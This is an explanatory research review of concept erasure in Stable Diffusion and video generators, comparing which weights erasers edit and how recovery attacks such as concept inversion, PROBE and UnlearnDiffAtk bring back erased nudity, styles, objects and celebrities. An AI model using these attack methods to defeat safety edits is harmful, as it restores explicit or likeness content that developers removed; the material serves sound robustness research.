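# How the edited part of a diffusion model affects whether erased concepts can be recovered

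## The parts of a text-to-image model and how erasure is tested

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as an artist's style, a kind of object, or nudity. Researchers turned to it because the alternatives were weak or took a lot of computation. The first public version of Stable Diffusion, the open text-to-image model used in most of this research, came with a filter for explicit images that anyone with the code could switch off. For version 2.0, the developers retrained the model on a filtered image collection, which took 150,000 GPU-hours and only partly worked. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 test prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0 and counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Their method instead edits the weights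 of the trained model, so there is no filter to remove.

An erased model often still produces the concept when given different inputs, such as odd wording or a specially chosen starting noise. A recovery attack tries to get the concept back in this way, without changing the model's weights. Whether it works could well depend on where the eraser made its edit. Most erasers change only one of a text-to-image model's distinct parts, so the part an attack acts on may be unchanged.

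### From prompt to image

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the model into a text encoder, a denoiser, and an autoencoder whose decoder produces the final picture.

The text encoder handles the prompt first. It is the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match captions with images. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a stored vector for each, and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer layers, so that each vector also reflects the words before it. The output is 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, including padding. CompVis' model card for a sister checkpoint, *Stable Diffusion v1-1*, describes the encoder as fixed and pretrained, meaning that CompVis trained the denoiser to use the encoder's output but didn't train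 the encoder itself. The encoder has about 123 million parameters, compared with the denoiser's 860 million, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

The denoiser, a type of network called a U-Net, starts from random noise. It works on a compressed version of the image, which for a picture 512 pixels square is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. At every step the network predicts how much of the grid's content is noise, and the sampler removes some of it. After a few dozen steps the decoder turns the clean grid into pixels. The network actually makes its prediction twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

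$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy grid at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt's vectors, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt's vectors, and $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. The guidance scale $\alpha$ is greater than 1, typically around 7.5, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely than the plain prediction would.

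The prompt enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers and nowhere else. The paper that introduced this design, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), gives the computation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ holds the image features that the denoiser has computed so far, $\tau(y)$ is the encoder's output for prompt $y$, and $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. So the query matrix $W_Q$ reads the image, while the key matrix $W_K$ and the value matrix $W_V$ read the text. Each position in the grid compares its query with the key of every token. The softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and the position receives a mix of the tokens' values in those proportions. A patch whose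 query matches the key for "church" gets most of its mix from the value for "church". A fourth matrix, the output projection, feeds the result back into the image features. Because $W_K$ and $W_V$ act on the text alone, a given prompt produces the same keys and values at every step and from every starting noise.

The other layers in the denoiser receive no direct input from the prompt. Self-attention layers pass information between positions in the grid, feed-forward layers transform each position separately, and residual blocks (convolutional layers with a shortcut around them) pick up local structure. The residual blocks also receive the step number (*Generative Models*, 2026). These other layers seem to hold a good deal of visual knowledge of their own. Gandikota and colleagues generated two similar pictures of a car, but only one prompt included the word "car". Self-attention contributed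 to the car's features in both pictures, while the contribution from cross-attention depended on whether the prompt included the word. This single example, from one pair of layers, suggests a division of labour but doesn't prove it.

### One loss, different weights

The method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ESD for short, starts from a target distribution in which an image $x$ becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

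$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

The original weights are $\theta^*$, the edited ones are $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets the strength. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to scale, the gradient of a log probability. Taking the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule therefore turns the formula into a target for the predicted noise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the resulting loss as a squared error:

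$$\mathcal{L}_{ESD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)]\Big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The target in the round brackets is the guidance formula with a negative scale, so the edited model learns to push away from the prompt by the amount $\eta$, rather than towards it as in ordinary sampling.

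Training needs only the concept's name, not images. At each step, the edited model generates a partly denoised grid from the name, and a frozen copy of the original predicts the noise with and without the name. The optimiser then moves the edited weights towards the target. Gandikota and colleagues take 1,000 such steps. Increasing $\eta$ erases more of the concept but does more damage to other images. For nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and cut a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% and cut it by 34%.

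The loss constrains only what the edited model predicts when given the concept's name. Any change in its prediction for an empty prompt is a side effect. The loss also doesn't specify which weights to train, so Gandikota and colleagues define two variants. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the denoiser's other layers.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) recommends ESD-x for artists' styles, because erasing "Van Gogh" with ESD-u also removed traces of his style from images in other artists' styles. It recommends ESD-u for nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention it. In its tests on the sexual category of prompts, at the same strength ($\eta = 3$), ESD-x lowered the average probability of inappropriate content from 0.35 to 0.23, and ESD-u lowered it to 0.12. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*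 (2024) also reports that training the non-cross-attention layers erased nudity better, and attributes this to those layers' more global effect.

The choice of loss also matters. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) trained only cross-attention with a different loss from ESD-x, got significantly less nudity, and concluded that good removal doesn't necessarily require changing the other layers. When two erasers differ in both loss and location, we can't safely attribute a difference in their results to location. Comparing ESD-x with ESD-u is useful because both use the same loss.

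### Which weights each method changes

Surveys sort erasers by the part of the model they change. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses three levels, which are the text encoder, cross-attention and the U-Net. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) has the most exact inventory. This audit loaded erased copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and listed the weights each eraser had changed. The table combines the audit's counts with the survey descriptions of three methods it did not cover.

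| Method | Weights it changes | Count by Shi and colleagues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Query, key, value and output projections in cross-attention | 64 modules | Cross-attention eraser |
| SDErasure, as audited | The same projections | 64 modules | Cross-attention eraser |
| UCE | Key and value projections | 32 tensors | Cross-attention eraser |
| MACE | Key and value projections | 32 tensors | Cross-attention eraser |
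| SPEED | Value projections | 16 tensors | Cross-attention eraser |
| Forget-Me-Not | Cross-attention layers | Not audited | Cross-attention eraser |
| ESD-u | 64 self-attention, 80 residual, 32 feed-forward and 42 other modules | 218 modules, none in cross-attention | Non-cross-attention eraser |
| SalUn | The denoiser weights with most influence on the concept | Not audited | Full-denoiser eraser |
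| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Not audited | Text-encoder eraser |

The cross-attention counts fit together. The denoiser has 16 cross-attention layers with four projections each, which makes 64, and an eraser that edits only keys and values changes 32. UCE doesn't train in the usual sense at all. Kim and Qi describe methods of its kind as solving a least-squares problem,

$$\min_W \left\| W c_{\text{erase}} - W_0\, c_{\text{target}} \right\|_2^2,$$

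so that the new matrix $W$ gives for "Van Gogh" roughly what the old matrix $W_0$ gave for "artist", with extra terms to protect other concepts. This is possible because keys and values depend on the text alone, and no picture enters the calculation.

ESD-u edits the layers that don't take the prompt as input (the "u" stands for unconditional), but people often treat it as an edit of the whole denoiser. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), for instance, describes it as fine-tuning all parameters. Kim and Qi make a different mistake when they write that ESD modifies cross-attention or "non-attention" modules, since 64 of the 218 modules in ESD-u are self-attention. ESD-x and ESD-u edit two sets of weights that don't overlap, so if ESD-u holds up better under some attack, the reason cannot be that it changed everything ESD-x changed and more.

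As the table shows, ESD-u alters neither the text encoder nor $W_K$ and $W_V$, so its keys and values for any prompt are identical to the original model's. The denoiser still receives the same information about the word "church", and only the layers that process it further have changed. UCE changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$. A text-encoder eraser such as AdvUnlearn leaves the whole denoiser unchanged.

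Models edited with the same named method can still differ, so results for "ESD" from two papers may well describe models with quite different amounts of editing. Shi and colleagues trained their ESD models for 200 steps, against 1,000 in the original work, at twice the learning rate. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) also used 200 steps per concept for ESD-x, at ten times the original rate. How much of the model SDErasure edits depends on the kind of concept, and the audit covers only its cross-attention setting.

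### What the attacker controls

Recovery attacks also enter at different points. They can be ranked from the most ordinary kind of control to the most invasive.

Anyone who uses an image generator controls the prompt. A prompt-level attack searches for a string of tokens that makes the erased model draw the concept. The model processes this string like any other prompt, through the text encoder and cross-attention, so if the attack succeeds, a user could in principle recover the concept by typing the string. Attacks differ in how much the attacker needs to know to find it. Zhang and colleagues describe one attack that needs a copy of the original denoiser as a guide, and another, UnlearnDiffAtk, that doesn't need the extra model.

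An attacker who controls word vectors can learn a new vector of 768 numbers and insert it where the encoder would have looked up a token's vector. The new vector need not resemble any vector in the vocabulary. It still passes through the encoder's transformer layers and through cross-attention, so an edit to either can interfere with the attack.

An attacker who controls the starting noise can use text-free inversion, which leaves the prompt empty and searches over the 16,384 numbers in the starting grid. Cross-attention still operates on the empty prompt's vectors, but no word refers to the concept. This tests whether the denoiser can form the concept without a textual cue, a case the ESD loss does not constrain.

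Internal activations are the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs, and changing them requires full access to the model. Shi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the original model's activations. These networks re-express a layer's activity as a small number of active features. The researchers picked features whose response to the concept weakened after erasure, and added the matching direction to the erased model's activations during generation. This brought back objects and nudity far more often than it brought back most styles.

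Someone who controls the weights can train the model further. The definition of a recovery attack used here excludes further training, and its results are harder to interpret because a model that draws a church again after training on pictures of churches may have kept the concept or relearned it.

A milder version of that problem affects every level above plain words, because the more numbers an attacker can set freely, the more of the concept the attack itself might supply. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, which adds directions that come from the original model and carry information about the target. Their comparison with random directions of the same size rules out that any disturbance of that size would bring the concept back, but they still say the model may be building the concept from the information they supply. A successful word attack is better evidence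 that the erased model kept some of the concept, because a short string of tokens can hold little information about a picture. For the same reason, a failed word attack is only weak evidence that the concept is gone.

### Measuring recovery and damage

The standard measure of recovery is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which a detector finds the erased concept in the image. The detector is usually an image classifier with a cut-off score, and it makes mistakes. Shi and colleagues set the cut-off for bicycles at 0.6 because a motorcycle could score as high as 0.41, and they warn that their Van Gogh classifier accepts a field of thick brushstrokes with no subject in it.

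ASR also depends on how well the erasure worked to begin with. The baseline rate is the share of ordinary prompts for which the erased model still shows the concept, before any attack. The recovered share corrects for it:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{baseline rate}}{100\% - \text{baseline rate}}$$

How much of an ASR counts as recovery depends on how often the erased concept still appears without an attack. After Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase "church", a classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of images from a plain prompt, because the edit had removed little more than details such as crosses. For "French horn", erased with the same method, the figure was 0.4%. If an attack reached an ASR of 60% on both, the recovered share would be 59.6 / 99.6, or about 60%, for the French horn, but only 5.8 / 45.8, or about 13%, for the church, since most of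 those churches would have appeared anyway.

The formula assumes that the unedited model would show the concept every time, but the original Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable church in only 73.8% of images. Measured against that ceiling, the same attack would have undone 5.8 of 19.6 percentage points, or 30% of the erasure. Recovered share is therefore too low for concepts that the original model drew unreliably. Some experiments avoid the correction by attacking only prompts on which the erasure had worked, so that the baseline rate is zero and ASR equals recovered share. Shi and colleagues do this, and had to set aside about a fifth of their candidate prompt and seed pairs because the erased model drew the concept without an attack.

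Damage to the rest of the model needs measures of its own, because a generator that produced only grey squares would resist every attack. FID compares generated images with real ones. A recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and FID is the distance between the two sets in mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

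The subscripts stand for real and generated images, and a lower score is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using the similarity CLIP computes between them, and higher is better. Researchers usually compute both scores on images generated from the captions in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs.

FID values from different papers are hard to compare. For the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gandikota and colleagues report 14.50 and Zhang and colleagues report 16.7. That 2.2-point gap is larger than the 1.5-point difference Zhang and colleagues report between the original model and an ESD model. Small changes are also easy to overinterpret. After nudity was removed, ESD-u scored 13.68, better than the unedited model, perhaps because COCO contains no nudity. Its CLIP score fell only from 0.1592 to 0.1585, and real photographs with their own captions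 scored 0.1561, lower than either model.

Neither measure closely tests the concepts near the erased one. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten object classes one at a time, a classifier's accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2% on average. A general score over everyday captions could easily miss such a loss.

### The limit to Stable Diffusion 1.x

Almost all the evidence on where to edit comes from Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family of models from 2022. Even the November 2026 audit used version 1.4 for its main experiments. This is useful because results from different groups concern the same network, but newer generators have a different layout.

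Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, a model from Black Forest Labs, replace the U-Net with a transformer that applies joint attention to text and image tokens. Both kinds of token produce queries, keys and values, so the text vectors take in information about the image and change from layer to layer. In part of FLUX, the same weights process both text and image tokens. Because the prompt does not enter through a separate set of layers, ESD-x and ESD-u have no exact equivalents in these models. One could edit only the projections for text tokens, but by the middle of the network those tokens also carry information about the image.

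The training procedure has changed too. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, and attributes this to the newer model's sampling scheme, flow matching, rather than its attention layers. That may be too strong, since *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which erases concepts from flow-matching models, includes ESD among its baselines. Concepts can clearly be erased from the newer models, but there is much less evidence about whether they can be recovered. The FLUX test by Shi and colleagues covered only one concept and one erasure method.

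## Concept inversion: seven erasure methods tested with a learned word

Concept inversion is a recovery attack that learns a new "word" for the erased concept. Pham, Marshall and Hegde (2023) introduced it in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* and tested it on five erasure methods. The conference version, by Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), covers seven, which were all the methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. Some later papers call the attack CCE, after the title. It has since become a common test, and *M-ErasureBench* (2025) includes learned words alongside other kinds of attack.

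The attack recovered erased concepts with all seven methods. Some methods edit cross-attention, some edit other layers of the denoiser, and two edit no weights. The study therefore also allows a rough comparison of components, though that wasn't its purpose.

### How the attack learns a word

The attacker has a copy of the erased model and some example pictures of the concept, and knows which method erased it. They can't change the model's weights.

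The attack borrows a technique called textual inversion, which other researchers had developed so that people could add their own subjects to an image generator. It adds a made-up word to the prompt and searches for the vector $v$ that the text encoder should look up for that word:

$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v))\right\|_2^2\right]$$

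Here $x$ is an example picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $z_t$ is the compressed picture with that noise mixed in, and $c(v)$ is the encoder's output for a prompt containing the new word. The loss is the same one used to train diffusion models, except that the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and only the 768 numbers in $v$ change. If some $v$ helps the denoiser predict the noise added to pictures of churches, the same $v$ should lead it to draw churches when it starts from pure noise.

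A learned vector can do things that a real word can't, because it can sit anywhere between or beyond the encoder's stored vectors, which are the only ones a typed prompt can use. The optimiser can also move it towards a good position in small steps instead of jumping from token to token. Erasure methods work from the concept's name. Their edits also affect similar wordings, but neither the ESD loss nor UCE's equation specifies what the model should do with a vector far from any word.

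This also limits what we can learn from the attack about everyday misuse. Nobody can type a learned vector into an ordinary prompt box, and Pham and colleagues accept that the attack has limited practicality. It tests whether any input at the position of a single word can still produce the concept.

Concept inversion needed a different objective for the two methods that edit no weights. Negative Prompt replaces the prediction for an empty prompt in the guidance formula with the prediction for the unwanted concept, so that sampling moves away from that concept. Safe Latent Diffusion works similarly, but adjusts the strength of the guidance according to the sampling step and how close the prompt is to the concept. Ordinary textual inversion failed against both methods because its loss ignores guidance. When Pham and colleagues included the guidance in the loss, the search found words that cancelled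 the guidance's effect.

### Which weights the tested models had changed

The same method name can refer to edits in different parts of the model, even within this study. The study used ESD-x, which edits cross-attention, to erase artists' styles, and ESD-u, which edits everything else in the denoiser, to erase objects, celebrities and nudity. The well-known object results for "ESD" therefore come from a method that doesn't edit cross-attention.

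Forget-Me-Not reduces the attention from image positions to the concept's tokens, and it usually trains the cross-attention layers. Pham and colleagues used it that way for styles, but for objects, celebrities and nudity they trained the layers outside cross-attention instead. For Selective Amnesia, they also trained cross-attention for styles and the other layers for objects. This method trains the model to generate a substitute (kangaroos, in the object test) when given the concept's name, while penalising changes to weights that matter for other images. For celebrities and nudity they ran the Selective Amnesia developers' script, and they don't say which layers it trains.

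Ablating Concepts makes the erased concept's name produce a broader or similar concept. It has versions that edit cross-attention, the text embedding or the whole denoiser, but Pham and colleagues don't say which they used. UCE edits the key and value projections in every cross-attention layer.

For objects, Pham and colleagues generated 500 images for each of ten classes and counted how often an image classifier's top prediction was the erased class. For celebrities, they erased Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie and scored the images with a celebrity detector. The unedited model scored 77.9% on objects and 90.9% on celebrities. In the table, "before" is the edited model's score with the concept's ordinary name, and "after" is its score with the learned word.

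| Method | Weights changed in the object test | Objects, before and after | Recovered share, objects | Celebrities, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser outside cross-attention | 0.2% → 60.1% | 60% | 0.4% → 60.7% |
| UCE | Keys and values in cross-attention | 2.9% → 59.4% | 58% | 0.0% → 62.3% |
| Ablating Concepts | Not stated | 0.04% → 45.5% | 45% | 1.9% → 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Denoiser outside cross-attention | 3.9% → 44.6% | 42% | 0.3% → 47.0% |
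| Selective Amnesia | Denoiser outside cross-attention | 10.6% → 40.3% | 33% | 4.8% → 67.1% |
| Negative Prompt | None | 28.6% → 76.2% | 67% | 44.7% → 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | None | 23.0% → 79.5% | 73% | 5.0% → 72.3% |

The ESD average contains a small error because the conference version gives 0.3% and 59.7% for tench, a kind of fish, when those were the first version's averages over all ten classes. With the first version's tench figures, the ESD averages are 0.3% and 59.7%, which makes no substantive difference.

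ESD-u and UCE edit non-overlapping parts of the denoiser, but their recovered shares are only two percentage points apart. The shares vary much more between classes. With ESD-u, the learned word scored 94.2% for parachutes and 28.6% for golf balls. With UCE, it scored 99.4% for French horns and 18.6% for golf balls. The ESD-u score for cassette players, 6.2%, is close to the unedited model's 6.4%, so it doesn't indicate failed recovery.

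The ranking also varies with the type of concept. After the attack, Selective Amnesia had the lowest score of the seven for objects, but it scored higher than both ESD and UCE for celebrities. It would be hard to derive a rule from these numbers that one part of the denoiser is safer to edit than another. ESD-u changed the parts of the denoiser outside the place where text enters, and a learned word still recovered most of its erased objects. Leaving those parts unedited therefore can't be the only reason concepts come back.

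For styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale whether a picture matched an artist's real work. The average rating rose from 1.31 with the artist's name to 3.85 with the learned word. These results can't be used to compare edited components, because ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia all edited cross-attention in this test. The study also has no confirmed case of an edited text encoder, so it doesn't show how well a learned word would work against AdvUnlearn.

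### Forget-Me-Not's three failures

Concept inversion had little success with three of the ten Forget-Me-Not object models (chain saw, church and the dog breed English springer). In all three, Forget-Me-Not edited the denoiser outside cross-attention, so one might take these results as evidence that such edits can really remove an object.

Pham and colleagues noticed that the same models also drew unrelated things badly. If a model can no longer draw most things well, its failure to draw a church is weak evidence that it has lost churches in particular. General damage is also consistent with how they trained these models. Forget-Me-Not's developers had published training scripts only for celebrities, so Pham and colleagues adjusted the training themselves until the erasure worked, and they don't mention a limit on the damage to other images.

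ESD-u edits the same region as Forget-Me-Not, but learned words still scored 64.0%, 87.4% and 48.2% against it on the same three classes. Editing outside cross-attention therefore doesn't fully explain why Forget-Me-Not resisted the learned words. Its loss or the strength of its training must also matter.

Damage is a likely but unproven explanation. Pham and colleagues support it with sample pictures and don't report FID or a similar score for the three models. They also didn't train milder versions to see whether the churches came back as general quality improved. Selective Amnesia shows the same pattern for nudity. Under attack, the average number of detections per type of exposed body part rose only from 2.5 to 5, compared with 99.75 for the unedited model. The erased model also did worse on unrelated concepts.

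But a damaged model can still be vulnerable to concept inversion, which worked on these ESD-u models even though they had lost a lot of general ability. In the 2023 version, erasing one object with ESD-u cut average accuracy on the other nine from 72.8% to 52.1%. Two of the figures for English springer appear to be swapped, and correcting this makes the drop larger, from about 78% to 49%. Gandikota and colleagues measured a drop only to 63.2% with their own ESD-u models, and their "church" model still drew a church more than half the time, compared with 0.8% for the model tested here.

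### The input-filtering hypothesis

Pham and colleagues think that erasers behave like input filters. A filter checks what comes in and blocks some of it, while the machinery behind it stays able to do what it always did. In terms of probability, a generator with weights $\theta$ has some chance $P_\theta(x\,|\,y)$ of producing an image $x$ from an input $y$. Erasers lower that chance for the concept's name and a few related inputs. To remove the concept altogether, they would have to lower the total over all inputs:

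$$P_\theta(x) = \sum_y P_\theta(x\,|\,y)\,P(y)$$

There are too many inputs to calculate this total directly. Pham and colleagues suggest training against adversarial inputs as a partial substitute.

The hypothesis is hardly in doubt for Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, since both leave the original weights intact. It is more interesting for ESD-u, which changes layers that never receive the prompt directly. Even an edit deep inside the denoiser can act like a filter if its training involves only the concept's name. This may be why ESD-u and UCE had such similar results. They edit different weights, but both define what should happen when the name appears and don't cover inputs that produce the same picture without it.

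As further evidence, Pham and colleagues learned words for Van Gogh's style on erased models and put them into the original Stable Diffusion, which then produced Van Gogh pictures. If the words had worked only by exploiting a quirk introduced by erasure, they probably would not have worked in a model without that quirk.

The learned word already produced the concept in the original model, so it seems more likely that the eraser blocked only some of the inputs that produce the concept than that it moved the concept to a new input. The conference version's claim that some degree of input filtering is occurring therefore fits the evidence better than the first version's stronger conclusion that erasers are "merely remapping the concept in token space".

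The evidence for transfer is also limited to sample pictures for one style and four methods, without success rates. Because the concept was a style, the three methods that edit weights (ESD, Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia) had all edited cross-attention. Pham and colleagues didn't show that words learned on the ESD-u object models work in the original model.

### Could the learned word supply the concept itself?

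Textual inversion was designed to add subjects that a generator has no name for. A sceptic could therefore argue that the attack teaches the erased model about churches from the example pictures, and that its success doesn't show the model had retained the concept.

Some results suggest that the example pictures do contribute something. With ESD-u, the learned word for "church" scored 87.4%, while the original model given the ordinary word scored 79.6%. People rated the recovered styles above the original model's outputs. For nudity, the average count per type of body part across the seven methods was 170.93 after the attack, compared with 99.75 for the original model. The optimiser fits the word to particular pictures, so the learned word can be a better prompt than the ordinary name. The model needn't have learned anything new, since the original may already have been able to generate churches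 that the word "church" didn't bring out. But the original model's score with the ordinary name shouldn't be treated as the upper limit for recovery.

Learning a word on the original model from the same pictures would give a fairer ceiling. Pham and colleagues made this comparison using CLIP scores and found that the erased models did about as well as the original, both at reproducing the concept and at placing it in new scenes. They don't report the matching classifier scores for each object.

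They also ran two controls to test the objection directly. The first used film characters. A search of LAION-5B, the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion, found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after the collection was released. Textual inversion on the unedited model worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 than for the other two.

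The second control used two small diffusion models trained from scratch on handwritten digits, one with every digit and the other without zeros. Textual inversion produced worse zeros from the model trained without them.

These controls make it unlikely that a single vector can produce any concept regardless of what the model knows. But a worse result is not a complete failure, and Pham and colleagues present both results as pictures rather than rates. Film characters and digits also differ from the concepts in the main experiment. A model can't easily guess the specific details of a face or a costume, whereas a church is a building with a tower, tall windows and perhaps a cross, and an erased model still knows about most of those. A learned word might combine such parts into a church even if the model's own concept of a church were gone.

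The most direct control would be an image model trained on everything except churches. If a learned word got that model to 20%, for example, only 40 points of ESD-u's 60% would count as surviving knowledge. The digit experiment is a toy version of this control.

Still, the same 768 numbers have to work from many different starting noises, so a learned word can supply much less of the picture itself than some other attacks can. *TINA+* (2026) reports that one form of text-free inversion can produce recognisable images of the target even from a randomly initialised network, which has had no training. Concept inversion suggests that the erased models kept most of what they need to draw the concept, though not necessarily a distinct, intact representation of it.

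### Learned words in erased video models

Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, extended the test to video generators, using two sizes of CogVideoX and one version of Wan2.2. They erased concepts with three methods. NegPrompt uses a negative prompt, SAFREE steers cross-attention activity while the model runs, and T2VUnlearning, the only one that changes the model itself, fine-tunes the weights.

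PROBE starts from the same loss as concept inversion and adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, v)\|_2^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat{z}_0(v,t) - z_0\|_2^2\right]$$

The added term compares the clean clip $\hat{z}_0$ that the model predicts with the real example $z_0$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Xie and colleagues say this keeps the search from finding things that often appear with the concept instead of the concept itself, such as grass and leashes when the concept is a dog. However, the predicted clean clip is calculated from the predicted noise, so the errors in the two predictions are proportional at any given noise level. The extra term probably helps mainly by giving more weight to the noisiest steps, where the broad layout takes shape. Without it, recovery of nudity from T2VUnlearning on the smaller CogVideoX fell from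 28.90% to 22.16%. On a fourth video model, HunyuanVideo, the term made recovery worse.

| Nudity rate | CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B | Wan2.2-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, no attack | 56.14% | 56.08% | 67.28% |
| NegPrompt, before and after | 42.82% → 56.16% | 47.08% → 61.76% | 56.12% → 65.28% |
| SAFREE, before and after | 35.16% → 56.16% | 38.48% → 58.32% | 45.76% → 51.68% |
| T2VUnlearning, before and after | 19.63% → 28.90% | 11.12% → 12.40% | 18.64% → 31.28% |

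Xie and colleagues conclude that erasure is more robust the deeper it reaches into the model. The table supports a difference between changing the weights and leaving them alone, but it includes only one weight-editing method, so it can't show which weights are best to change.

Recovery from T2VUnlearning was also far weaker than from the image erasers. For nudity on CogVideoX-2B, the recovered share is about 12%, or 25% if we take the original model's rate as the ceiling. For ten object classes on that model, average classifier accuracy rose from 7.44% to only 10.32%. Human raters saw less of the erased objects after the attack than before it, so the small rise in accuracy is poor evidence that the objects survived erasure. Their ratings for celebrities also fell.

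The search itself may be part of the reason. When Xie and colleagues started it from the erased concept's word vector, they reached the 28.90% in the table, but when they started from a random vector, they got 19.43%, slightly below the rate with no attack. This is evidence against the idea that the method can force any concept into any model. It also means that a search may fail only because it started in the wrong place. Searching outside the vocabulary did seem to help, because P4D-K, an attack that searches for real tokens, reached only 20.45% on the same erased model.

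PROBE also reports rates for the kind of transfer that Pham and colleagues showed only in pictures. Words learned on the T2VUnlearning model raised the nudity rate from 42.82% to 60.02% under NegPrompt and from 35.16% to 41.63% under SAFREE. Since NegPrompt and SAFREE leave the original weights in place, a word that gets past the weight edit evidently means much the same thing in the unedited network. However, the word was fitted to example clips that also came from the unedited model, which may explain some of that agreement.

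## UnlearnDiffAtk: adversarial words optimised against the erased model

UnlearnDiffAtk, unlike concept inversion, searches for text that anyone could type. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *To Generate or Not?*, and several of them later built AdvUnlearn, which erases concepts by editing the text encoder. The attack takes an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a wheat field in Van Gogh's style, and adds a few tokens to the front that usually look like nonsense to a human reader. It succeeds if a detector then finds the erased concept in the picture.

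In the style and object tests, the prompt keeps the concept's name, so the attack tests whether a small change in the surrounding wording can undo the erasure. The attacker needs the erased model's weights to find the tokens, but not to use them. Zhang and colleagues kept each prompt's starting noise fixed, so a success shows that the tokens work from one starting noise, whereas a learned word has to work from many different ones.

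### The erased model as its own classifier

A text-to-image model can also classify pictures, although nobody trained it to. Suppose we add noise to a photograph of a church and ask the model to predict that noise twice, once with the prompt "a church" and once with "a dog". The prompt with the smaller error describes the photograph better. If all candidate prompts are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule turns the errors into probabilities:

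$$p_\theta(c_i\,|\,x) = \frac{\exp(-E(c_i))}{\sum_j \exp(-E(c_j))}, \qquad E(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $z_t$ is its compressed version with noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, and $E(c)$ is the average denoising error with prompt $c$.

UnlearnDiffAtk applies this classifier to the erased model, whose weights are $\theta$. The attacker picks a target picture that shows the concept and looks for the prompt $c'$ that the erased model would rate as its most probable description. Computing that probability directly would mean measuring the error for many other prompts too. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with an inequality, $\exp(a-b) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\exp(2a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp(-2b)$, which separates the error for $c'$ from the error for each competing prompt. The competing terms don't depend on $c'$, so they drop out,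 and the final objective is

$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c')\|_2^2\right]$$

The same objective follows without the inequality, because when the list of competitors is fixed, the only way to make $c'$ more probable is to lower its own error.

Concept inversion minimises the same loss, but UnlearnDiffAtk must produce tokens from CLIP's vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 49,000 entries, so each added token carries less than 16 bits of information.

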